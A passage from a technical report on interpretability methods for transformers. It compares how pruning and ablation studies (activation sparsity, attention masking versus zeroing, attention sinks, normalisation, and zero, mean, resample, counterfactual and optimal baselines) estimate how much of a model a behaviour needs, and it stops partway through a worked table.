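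*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) measures "functional sparsity", the share of activations that can be set to zero before performance drops noticeably. Its top-p rule sorts a layer's activations by absolute value and keeps the largest ones until their absolute values add up to a fraction p of the layer's total. For example, the absolute values of the activations 5, −3, 1, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 sum to 10. With p = 0.9, the rule keeps the first three, whose absolute values sum to 9, and sets the other three to zero, for a sparsity of 50%.

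They applied the rule in every layer, lowered p step by step, and recorded accuracy on nine benchmarks of reasoning, reading and general knowledge. The critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. They measured it for the full activation (SiLU(g) × u or its GELU equivalent) and for the gate's output alone.

| Critical sparsity (%) | Full activation | Gate output only |
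|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66 | 40 |

Larger models generally tolerate more sparsity, though in the Qwen family the 3B model reached 71% and the 7B model only 61%. Critical sparsity also varied a good deal between tasks. The lower figures for the gate fit the arithmetic above, because a small gate output can still produce a large activation if u is large.

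About half of Llama 3.1 8B's MLP activations can be removed with almost no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that many small activations cancel or don't matter, at least for the tasks tested. But the result falls far short of isolating a circuit, because the remaining 48% amounts to some 220,000 neurons at each token position, and the rule chooses them afresh for every token. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure, because most of the benchmarks are multiple choice, and a model's accuracy stays the same as long as the right option remains the most probable, even if all the probabilities have shifted.

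### Reproducing the whole distribution

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, used a stricter measure and reached a less encouraging answer. They studied 13 language models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights on 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia. For each passage they looked for the part of the model that could reproduce its probabilities for every possible next token. They compared the two sets of probabilities by total variation distance:

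δ = ½ Σ |P_full(v) − P_pruned(v)|, summed over all tokens v

This is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

The components here are connections, not neurons. One kind carries what a single head moves from one token to another, and another carries the output of an entire MLP layer at one token. Kervadec and colleagues start at the final output and work backwards. At each point they keep the connections whose vectors are large, measured by the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and set the rest to zero. They call what is left a trace. By varying the size threshold they get traces from very small to nearly complete, and they define computation density as the area under the curve of δ against the share of connections kept:

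ρ = ∫₀¹ δ(s) ds

If a few connections were enough, δ would drop to zero almost at once and ρ would be near 0. If the error fell in a straight line from 1 to 0, ρ would be 0.5.

The results were close to the straight line. In all 13 models, the average error fell roughly in proportion to the share of connections kept, with no point at which a small trace suddenly became good enough. Individual passages differed widely. Some traces needed few connections, while one had a density of 0.8. The densities of the same passages in two different models had an average correlation of 0.48, so some of the variation comes from the text. For instance, rare words went with higher density.

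The method behind the straight line has both of the weaknesses described above. It ranks connections by size, so it can't distinguish a thousand small vectors that point the same way from a thousand that cancel, and it may keep a large vector that doesn't affect the next token. It also sets the connections it prunes to zero, which removes their constant contribution along with whatever was specific to the passage. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends on how they find the trace, and that replacing a connection with its average might have been more accurate. Both weaknesses would tend to make the computation look denser than it is. The estimate could also err in the other direction, because a pruned network can reproduce an output by a route that the intact network didn't use, as the four-neuron example showed.

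Ranking by size has some value. In OLMo 2 7B, one of the models, the traces did better than random traces of the same size throughout. But the density estimate comes from a pruning test and has the same problems as that test, so using it as firm proof that pruning tests fail because the computation is dense would be circular. The safer conclusion is that keeping the largest connections and zeroing the rest doesn't yield a small pathway that reproduces the full distribution.

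### What a single neuron depends on

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked a more local question: how many earlier components does it take to determine one MLP neuron's pre-activation? (FFN, for feedforward network, is another name for the MLP layer.) Because the residual stream is a sum, so is the pre-activation:

z = (Σ cₛ ⟨w, uₛ⟩) / Z + b

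Each earlier component s adds a fixed output vector uₛ to the stream, scaled by its activation cₛ. The neuron's input weights are w, its constant is b, and ⟨w, uₛ⟩ measures how well the component's output lines up with those weights. Z is the number by which the normalisation step divides. A component's relevance to the neuron is the variance of its term across many texts:

R = ⟨w, uₛ⟩² × Var(cₛ / Z)

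This improves on ranking by size alone, because even a large component gets a low score if it points in a direction that doesn't affect the neuron or if it contributes the same amount on every input.

Knittel and Pfister tested four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 0.5B. For each neuron, they kept the most relevant components, replaced every other term with its average, and compared the result with the true pre-activation. When they kept 5% of the components, the altered pre-activation still predicted whether the neuron was active, with a score above 0.9 in most layers (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In the last layer of GPT-2 small, 5% is about 2,100 components per neuron.

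Here, a neuron counts as "active" if its activation is above 0.5. A GELU neuron with a negative pre-activation always falls well below that threshold, so this score excludes the whole region in which Kong and colleagues found grammatical information. A second measure, the correlation between the altered and true pre-activations, covers the full range and was consistently strong when 10% or more of the components were kept.

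These tests also disturb the network less than a real removal would, because they change the input of one neuron at a time, keep Z at its original value and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Knittel and Pfister therefore ran a harder test in which every MLP neuron in every layer received only the components selected for it, so that errors could build up from layer to layer. Perplexity barely changed under moderate pruning. With further pruning it rose faster, and the selections gradually lost their advantage over a simpler method that keeps the same components for all neurons. They lost it when between 10% and 5% of components were kept in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% in the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen, whose neurons are gated.

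### Narrow behaviours

The smallest numbers come from studies of a single behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". About 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both the keep-only and the remove-only test, with the other MLP neurons set to their averages. A small group of neurons can therefore control one grammatical choice even in a model with dense activations, where few are exactly zero.

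Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for such groups without choosing the behaviours in advance. They ran ten million prompts through the same Llama model and grouped neurons that were repeatedly important together. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Setting these six to zero changed the predictions drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. In the reverse test, they kept the six, along with four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those layers, which gave a median divergence of only 0.053.

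The same group of six neurons shows how little we can learn from removing neurons one at a time. Shilov and colleagues zeroed the other neurons in those layers and removed members of the group in every combination. Removing any one of them left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, almost the same as with all six in place. Removing the two most useful raised it to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20.

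On new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, compared with 3% for randomly assembled groups. They accounted for the contributions of at least twelve layers in 3.3% of cases. The remaining 90% or so of prompts may depend on many neurons at once, or the search may have missed the right groups. Shilov and colleagues state that failing to find a group doesn't prove that none exists.

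### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it removes | Replacement | What has to survive | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szatkowski and colleagues | MLP activations, chosen anew for each token | Zero | Accuracy on nine benchmarks | 26–56% of activations |
| Kervadec and colleagues | Connections, mostly from attention | Zero | Probabilities of all next tokens | No small share |
| Knittel and Pfister | Inputs to one MLP neuron | Average | Whether that neuron is active | About 5% of inputs |
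| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons | Average | Logit difference between two verb forms | About 200 neurons |

These results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Most importantly, they differed in which parts of the model's output had to survive pruning. A logit difference between "have" and "has" is unaffected by anything that raises or lowers both logits equally, including most of what the model has computed about the topic and style of the text. The neurons responsible for that can be removed without changing the score, but they have to stay if the pruned model must reproduce the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The same difference appears within a single study. In OLMo 2 7B, a trace with 30% of the connections was on average enough to recover the most likely next token, although the rest of the distribution was still far from the full model's.

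The studies also differ in whether they make one selection for the whole model or many separate ones. If 20 neurons each depend on a separate five of 100 earlier components, each neuron needs only 5% of its inputs, but deleting any of the 100 components disturbs some neuron. So Knittel and Pfister can be right that each neuron has few important inputs, even if the model as a whole uses nearly all of its components.

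Finally, Kervadec and colleagues' density estimate mostly reflects attention connections. In a model with 32 heads, the twentieth token in a passage receives 640 attention connections in each layer and one from the MLP layer. Even if a large share of the connections in that graph are necessary, we can infer little about how many MLP neurons are necessary. The other three studies provide little evidence about attention.

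The evidence suggests that small groups of neurons can explain some narrow behaviours but not next-token prediction in general, though the size of the gap is still uncertain. It is therefore reasonable to hypothesise that a pathway of a few hundred neurons produces a grammatical choice in a GELU or SiLU model. But we can't confirm this by checking that the other neurons were off, because their activations weren't zero. We have to show that their contributions made no difference to the behaviour, which requires a way of removing them that doesn't itself distort the result.

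## Why can attention not be cut one connection at a time?

The connections inside an attention head are not independent, because the head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens. Removing one connection can strengthen all the others, whereas setting one MLP neuron to zero at least leaves the other neurons in its layer unchanged. The effect of removing a connection therefore depends on whether we let the others strengthen.

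### One attention head

For the token at position i, a head computes

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d
αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)
oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here qᵢ is the query of token i, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the number of entries in a key. The scores are s, the attention weights are α, and the head's output is o. The sums run over all tokens visible from position i.

An exponential is never zero, so every visible token gets a positive weight. The weights also share one denominator, so changing one changes the others.

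Suppose a head attends to three tokens with scores 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the values are the single numbers 10, 0 and −20, the output is 6 + 0 − 2 = 4.

### Two ways to remove a token

We can zero a token, which deletes its term from the weighted sum and leaves the other weights unchanged. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax has the same effect as setting its value to zero. We can also mask the token by setting its score to −∞ before the softmax. Its exponential is then zero, and the remaining weights increase so that they sum to one. Masking the first token leaves exponentials of 3 and 1, so the other weights become 0.75 and 0.25 and the output becomes −5.

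| Token removed | Output after zeroing | Change | Output after masking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | 6 | −5 | 9 |
| Second | 4 | 0 | 5.71 | −1.71 |
| Third | 6 | −2 | 6.67 | −2.67 |
| Sum of changes | | 4 | | 4.62 |

Each change is the original output minus the new one. The changes from zeroing add up to the output, 4, because they are the terms of the sum. The changes from masking add up to about 4.62, so we can't treat them as shares of the output. Zeroing the second token has no effect because it adds nothing to the sum, but masking it changes the output because its 30% of the attention goes to the other two tokens.

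In general, the two changes are

zeroing: α v
masking: α (v − o) / (1 − α)

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) derives the second formula. Masking compares a token's value with the head's output instead of with zero, as zeroing does. It has the same effect as replacing the token's value with the weighted average of the other tokens' values, so it is an ablation whose baseline changes with every input.

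*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows that masking a token is the same as zeroing its attention weight and then dividing the remaining weights by their sum. That sum is 0.9 when the third token is cut and 0.4 when the first is cut, so the choice between masking and zeroing matters most for the tokens that get the most attention.

The problem with zeroing is that zero may be an arbitrary value. If we add 20 to all three values, the output also rises by 20, because the weights sum to one. A later layer can subtract this 20, so the model computes the same function. The values are now 30, 20 and 0, and zeroing the three tokens changes the output by 18, 6 and 0 instead of 6, 0 and −2. The changes from masking stay the same. This is a practical concern in GPT-2, which adds a learned constant to every value vector.

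Masking works poorly on groups of tokens. If we mask the first two tokens together, only the third is left and the output falls by 24 to −20, although the changes from masking each token separately add up to only 7.29. We can't mask all three tokens, because the head would have nothing to attend to.

### What each cut measures

Zeroing measures how much the output depends on what the head reads from a token, given where the head attends. Masking measures what the head would output if it couldn't attend to that token and its attention went to other tokens instead. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and adds a third edit, which keeps the attention weight but replaces the token's value with one from another input.

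Masking is the basis of attention knockout, a common method for tracing which tokens pass information to which. Descriptions of the method don't always specify which cut it uses. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) attributes it to Geva and colleagues and describes it as zeroing the attention weights between two positions, which could mean masking the score before the softmax or zeroing the weight after it. *Back to the Question* (2026), on how irrelevant images distract models that read both images and text, specifies −∞ before the softmax. It adds that all other attention connections remain unchanged, which is true of their scores, but their weights increase. If accuracy falls after a knockout, the cause may be the missing information or the extra attention to the remaining tokens.

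Control knockouts help separate these causes. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks one kind of connection at a time, in every head of four consecutive layers, and blocks other kinds in the same layers for comparison. If only one kind affects the model's decision, general disruption is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison is fair only if the control connections carried a similar share of attention, because blocking 1% of a head's attention hardly changes the other weights.

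We can also freeze the attention pattern by recording the weights in the intact model and holding them fixed while we remove other components. The head then computes an ordinary weighted sum, and no weight gets redistributed. But we lose every effect that a component has on where the head attends. Suppose an earlier component raises the first token's score from 0 to 1.79. Removing that component changes the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and the output to −2. With a frozen pattern, the output stays at 4 and the component seems to have no effect.

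In the IOI circuit, for example, freezing the attention patterns would hide the S-Inhibition Heads' effect on the Name Movers' attention. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) raises the same objection to an attribution method that treats attention weights as constants.

### When tokens cover for each other

Masking can also miss tokens that matter. In an example from Edin and colleagues, two tokens have weights of 0.5 and the same value, 1, while a third has almost no weight and a value of 0. If we mask either of the first two, its weight shifts to the other and the output stays at 1, an effect they call attention self-repair. The output drops to 0 only if we mask both. Zeroing would have detected each token, because zeroing either one lowers the output to 0.5.

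Methods that use slopes instead of actual removals have the same blind spot. The slope of the output with respect to a token's score is

∂o/∂s = α (v − o)

which is zero whenever the token's value equals the output, however large its weight.

Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they tested, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. They looked at the top 1% of attention weights by estimated effect, and counted a case if at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects. These thresholds are arbitrary, so the counts are only rough. But in the cases they identified in Llama 3.2 1B, masking the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of masking each one alone.

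Attention scores cause another problem, because each one is the product of a query and a key. In a second example from Edin and colleagues, a component outputs 3, which is multiplied by 4 to give a query of 12 and by 5 to give a key of 15. The score is their product, 180. Cutting either connection alone reduces the score to zero, so each cut has an effect of 180. The two effects add up to 360, twice the effect of removing the component altogether.

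Edin and colleagues designed a gradient method, GIM, to correct for these interactions. On the MIB benchmark, it averaged 2.13 on the score that rewards anything that raises performance, compared with 1.56 for the best older method they ran on every task. On the score that penalises departures from the full model in either direction, GIM did about as well as that older method. Correcting for the interactions clearly helps find components that improve performance, but there is weaker evidence that it gives a more accurate account of the model.

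### Attention sinks

Often no token is useful to an attention head, but the head's weights must still sum to one. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) describes how models learn to put the unneeded weight on a fixed position, usually the first token, and to make that token's value vector small. Such a token is called an attention sink.

We can add a sink to the three-token example by giving a fourth token an exponential of 90 and a value of 0. The sink gets 90% of the attention, the other weights shrink to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the output falls to 0.4. Zeroing the sink has no effect, but masking it restores the old weights and raises the output to 4, so the choice of cut determines whether the sink counts as irrelevant or as the most important token. The sink also makes masking and zeroing nearly equivalent for the other tokens, because most of the attention removed from a masked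 token goes to the sink. Masking the first token now changes the output by 0.61, and zeroing it changes the output by 0.60.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found the same contrast in pretrained vision transformers. For sinks with very small values, zeroing the value was harmless, but removing the attention to the sink or giving it an ordinary value disrupted the model's final representations. They also found sinks with values of normal size, which add roughly the same vector to every token that attends to them, and removing the contribution of one of these was harmful. The two types look alike in a plot of attention weights, so the weights alone can't show whether a sink is safe to zero.

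Even a small value vector can matter. Zheng and colleagues studied a transformer that controls a robot in simulated kitchen tasks. Its input starts with a special token that behaves like a sink. In one layer, this token's value vector had length 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens. They edited the token in several ways and measured the change in the robot's planned actions from 15 starting states, and then its success over 250 attempts.

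| Edit to the sink | Median change in planned actions | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Value zeroed | 0.238 | 140 |
| Token masked | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value taken from another starting state | 0.003 | 107 |

Here zeroing changed the actions more than six times as much as masking, the opposite of what we would expect from a sink that contributes nothing. Swapping in the value from another starting state made almost no difference, so the rest of the network seems to depend on the value as a constant. Zeroing it also improved the robot's success rate, by 13 percentage points in this run and 6 in a second one, so a large change in output isn't always damage. Zheng and colleagues report the improvement for only one trained model and don't identify its cause.

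### Turning off a whole head

Sinks also complicate the removal of entire heads. In the intact model, an idle head outputs approximately the value of its sink. Unless that value is close to zero, zeroing the head removes a vector that later layers receive even when the head is idle.

Some recent models have a built-in off switch. Wang describes the one in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which adds a learned term to the softmax denominator:

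α = exp(s) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(s))

This works like an extra token whose value is zero, so the attention weight it receives adds nothing to the output. A real token with a learned value would not be equivalent, because its value would contribute to the output. The ordinary sink may remain even with a switch. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a similar parameter.

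Other designs replace the softmax more thoroughly. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes one that subtracts a threshold from the weights and applies ReLU, which allows exact zeros. Another applies a sigmoid to each score separately. Without a shared denominator, masking a score and zeroing its weight would have the same effect.

In standard models, attention to the first token is an unreliable sign that a head is idle. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 rules for identifying inactive heads in 14 language models. They applied each rule to every input separately, zeroed the heads it selected and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They could zero 4.6% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original when they selected heads by attention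 to the first token, and 12.2% when they used the best of the other 11 rules for each model. Choosing the best of 11 rules inflates the second figure somewhat, but in OLMo 2 7B the figures were 0.4% and 8.3%. In most models, the best rule selected heads whose outputs were small compared with those of other heads in the same layer.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to the first-token rule. In three models, removing the heads that attended most to the first token, one at a time, had little effect on MMLU scores. But removing heads one at a time can't show whether they compensate for each other.

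A head may also be idle on some texts and active on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on text from the code-sharing site GitHub, where the model's predictions relied strongly on it. The head would have appeared dispensable in a removal test that used only Wikipedia.

The best-known early result on removing heads looks much more dramatic. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, of an English–Russian translation model. The model lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. A model trained on film subtitles lost 0.25 points when they removed 44 heads. The last heads removed tended to have recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking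 a verb to its object.

Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and kept training the encoder while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could adapt to the removal of the others. Their experiment shows that a translation model can work with ten encoder heads, but the removed heads may still have contributed to the original model.

### Normalisation

The normalisation steps also have a shared denominator, which depends on every component that writes to the residual stream. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), with a root mean square of √12.5, or about 3.54, so RMSNorm turns it into (0.85, 1.13). If we remove the second component, the stream is (3, 0), with a root mean square of 2.12, and RMSNorm turns it into (1.41, 0). The first component's output has not changed, but later layers receive it as 1.41 instead of 0.85.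 LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, but otherwise has the same effect.

Removing a single component from a large model usually amplifies the rest only slightly. If the component accounts for 1% of the stream's squared length and is at right angles to the rest, removing it amplifies everything else by about 0.5%. The effect can be much larger in a keep-only test. If zeroing everything outside the pathway leaves 10% of the squared length, normalisation amplifies what remains by a factor of about 3.2. The next normalisation step scales whatever a pruned network leaves in the stream back up to full size, so a weak signal can look like a strong one.

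We can prevent this by freezing the denominator at its value in the intact model, as Knittel and Pfister did when they tested individual neurons. The first component stays at 0.85 after we remove the second. The drawback is similar to that of freezing attention. The frozen version isolates a component's direct contribution but leaves out its influence on the scale of everything else. That influence is one reason other components seem to compensate for a removed one.

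### Why one score per token isn't enough

It would be convenient if each token had a score that we could subtract from the model's output when we remove the token. Leemann and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no transformer works this way. They consider models that sort texts into two classes, and write the additive rule as

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w₁(t₁) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

F is the model's log odds for one of the classes, b is a constant, and wᵢ(tᵢ) is the score of token tᵢ at position i. The theorem covers transformers without positional embeddings, the vectors that many models add to mark each token's position. If the rule has to hold for every sequence up to some maximum length of at least two, and at least one token has a non-zero score at the second position or later, then no choice of weights can make the transformer follow the rule, no matter how many heads or layers it has.

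The proof uses sequences that repeat one token, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on. All k copies have the same value v and the same weight 1/k, so the head outputs k × (1/k) × v = v. This output is the same for every k, and so is everything that later layers compute from it, including the log odds. But if "perfect" has a score of 1.5, the additive rule requires the log odds to rise by 1.5 with every copy, so the model can't follow that rule.

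Most real models receive information about position, so they could in principle tell the sequences apart. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size still couldn't undo the averaging for every possible sequence, and they tested this on artificial data. They generated texts from ten words with fixed scores, so that the true log odds were exactly additive, and trained several models on them. BERT and GPT-2 models gave nearly the same output however many times "perfect" was repeated, while a simple ReLU network came close to the additive rule. The proof also applies only to sequences that consist entirely of one token. If every input starts with a special token, that special token receives a smaller share of attention as the other token is repeated more often, so the head's output can depend on the number of repeats.

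The theorem rules out using one fixed score per token to predict the effect of deleting tokens from sequences of every length. The effect depends on which tokens remain, because both α and o in the masking formula change when other tokens do. The theorem does not prove that pruning gives wrong answers. It applies to input tokens, not heads or neurons, and for one fixed input we can always divide the output into a sum, as zeroing did with 6, 0 and −2.

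Leemann and colleagues therefore propose two numbers for each token, one for how much attention it attracts and one for what it contributes. They used these numbers to predict how the model's output would change when up to ten words were removed from a text, and the squared error was up to 70% lower than with the next-best method. Removing a connection likewise requires choosing both where its share of the attention goes and what value, if any, replaces the one it carried.

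## What value should replace a removed component?

Masking an attention connection at least comes with its own replacement, the average of the other tokens' values. For a head, a neuron or an MLP layer, the experimenter has to supply one. If A(x) is the component's activation on input x, D a set of inputs and ã the baseline, the five common choices are

zero: ã = 0
mean: ã = the average of A(x′) over all x′ in D
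resample: ã = A(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D, independently of x
counterfactual: ã = A(π(x)), where π(x) is a prompt matched to x that lacks only the information under study
optimal: ã = a*, the constant that does the least damage to the model's output on average over D

| Ablation | Question | Data needed | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component adds nothing? | None | Nothing |
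| Mean | Does the component's variation across D matter? | A dataset | Whatever is the same across D |
| Resample | Does it matter which input from D the component received? | A dataset | Whatever is the same across D, plus the usual amount of variation |
| Counterfactual | Does the component carry this particular information? | A matched prompt for every input | Everything the two prompts share |
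| Optimal | How well can the model do if the component carries no information about the input? | A dataset, a measure of damage and a fitting procedure | The most helpful constant |

Papers use these names inconsistently. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample ablation" for replacing a component's value with one from a matched prompt, which this report calls "counterfactual ablation".

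### Zero is just another number

Zero is as arbitrary for a whole component as it is for an attention value. If a component outputs 49 or 51 depending on the input, and a later layer subtracts 50, zeroing the component does damage that is almost entirely unrelated to how it distinguishes inputs. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation in the IOI study because later components may rely on a component's average output as a fixed bias, and because zeroing gave noisy results.

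Zeroing also changes a component's output more on some inputs than on others. If the output is 2 on one prompt and 6 on another, the change is three times as large on the second. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore treats each zero, mean or resample ablation as one point on a scale of doses, where the dose depends on the data.

For some units, zero is a reasonable baseline. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on many ordinary inputs. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, so a model trained with it has learned to work without them. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the entries of attention heads' weighted sums of values and found that most were spread roughly evenly around zero, though a minority had their peaks elsewhere. They then overwrote a random half of these entries in four transformers, trying each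 entry's most common value as well as the usual baselines, and measured how often the top prediction was right.

| Accuracy (%) | Intact | Most common value | Mean | Zero | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0–29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT Base (images) | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

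The three constants did about equally well, as we would expect if most entries are centred on zero. Resampling did much worse, but the replacement values came mostly from artificial inputs such as random characters and random pixels, so this is a harsher test than resampling from ordinary data.

### The mean of what?

Mean ablation is defined only relative to a dataset. In every IOI sentence, one name occurs twice. If a head signals this repetition in the same way each time, its average output over IOI sentences contains the full signal, so mean ablation doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the signal but keeps what the two sets of sentences have in common, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name.

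Mean and resample ablation both delete what varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant. Miller and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because an experimenter can study one language task without also knocking out general grammar. But a circuit found this way accounts only for the difference between the prompts and the reference dataset. Averaging over all of Wikipedia will remove more, so the circuit will probably need to be larger.

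How the average is computed also matters. Wang and colleagues took a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, averaged over 20,000 prompts at each token position, but their prompts differed in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there would have been that prompt's own activation. They avoided this by pooling all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

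Resampling needs the same dataset as mean ablation. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many different activations. The two would agree if everything downstream were linear, but transformers are nonlinear, so resampling isn't just a noisy version of mean ablation.

*Causal scrubbing*, which describes a way to test explanations by resampling, argues against replacing a removed component with either zero or its mean. The mean may be a value the component never outputs, a problem discussed in the next section, and inserting such a value can shift the model's answers in an arbitrary direction. Suppose a model predicts a number, and its predictions happen to rise whenever one irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on inputs where the predictions are usually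 too high, because it increases the error, and harmful on inputs where they are usually too low, because it reduces the error. Resampling avoids this mistake because it inserts only values the component actually produces, which make no difference if the component is irrelevant.

### Counterfactual prompts

Counterfactual ablation is the most precise of the five because the experimenter chooses exactly what to change. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter an IOI prompt in which the names appear in the order John, Mary, John, and each traces something different.

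| Change | Names in order | What the ablation traces |
|---|---|---|
| New names, same pattern | Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| The other name recurs | John, Mary, Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| No name recurs | John, Mary, Alice | Whether a name is repeated at all |
| All names new, none recurs | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

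A head that stores the fact that the first name recurs would have no effect in the first experiment but could have a large effect in the second. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If that input replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random one rather than producing the right name. They still favour this kind of ablation because it sets components only to values they would take on some input.

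The method depends on prompts that line up token by token. Li and Janson give the pair "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so a component working on "city" in the first prompt would receive its activation for "a" from the second. For many behaviours, including most we would want to study in ordinary text, no well-matched prompt exists.

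Keeping so much in place can also make the test too easy. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments, good scores were much easier to get by pasting in activations from other prompts than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying and much less complete.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson offer a way to compare the baselines by distinguishing two kinds of damage that overwriting an activation can do. Deletion removes information about the input that later components would have used, and spoofing inserts misleading information. A spoofed model may treat the input as if it were a different one, or it may receive a nonsensical combination of signals and respond in a way it never does to real inputs.

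In their example, a classifier must tell two equally common inputs apart and relies entirely on one component to do so. It normally gives the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information were missing, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from its original answer would be log 2, or about 0.69. But if we paste in the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. Both cases remove the component's information about the input, so the extra divergence in the second case comes from the false information that replaced it.

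This example also shows that spoofing isn't confined to unnatural activations. The pasted value is one the component produces on half of all inputs.

To find out how much a component's information matters, we should measure deletion without spoofing. Li and Janson first require the replacement to be independent of the input, which they call total ablation. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all qualify. Counterfactual ablation is partial, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original and its activation may still contain useful information. Adding random noise to an activation is also partial. By the same definition, Wang and colleagues' version of the mean is partial, since it depends on which template the input follows.

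### Why no total ablation does less damage than the best constant

Let M(x) be the model's normal output and M(x, a) its output when we set the component to a. The damage done by a constant a is

g(a) = the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over x in D

where L measures the difference between two outputs, such as KL divergence. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that makes g as small as possible.

No total ablation can do less average damage than replacing the component with a*. Any total ablation draws its replacement value from some distribution, which for zero and mean ablation contains a single value. Since the draw is independent of the input, the inputs that receive a particular value a are a fair sample of D, and the average damage on them is g(a). The overall damage is therefore an average of g(a) over the values drawn. Since no g(a) is smaller than g(a*), their average can't be either.

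Li and Janson conclude that any damage another total ablation does beyond g(a*) is due to spoofing, because the best constant removes just as much information about the input but does less harm. They don't claim that the damage g(a*) comes only from deletion, since every possible value may mislead the model a little.

The proof depends on independence, so it doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, which can do less damage by leaking information. It also assumes we have found the true minimum. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which may stop at a good value rather than the best one.

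No constant does better than the mean when L is squared distance and the output depends linearly on the component, through a linear map that doesn't vary with the component's activation. Optimal ablation extends this idea to nonlinear networks.

### Four baselines on one component

Suppose that a component outputs A = 2 or A = 6 with equal chance, and that the rest of the network computes

y = 3 ReLU(1 − A) + ReLU(A − 4)

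The first term is zero for both natural values, so y is 0 when A = 2 and 2 when A = 6. We measure damage as the squared difference between the ablated and original outputs, averaged over the two cases.

| Ablation | Value inserted | Ablated y | Damage when y should be 0 | Damage when y should be 2 | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
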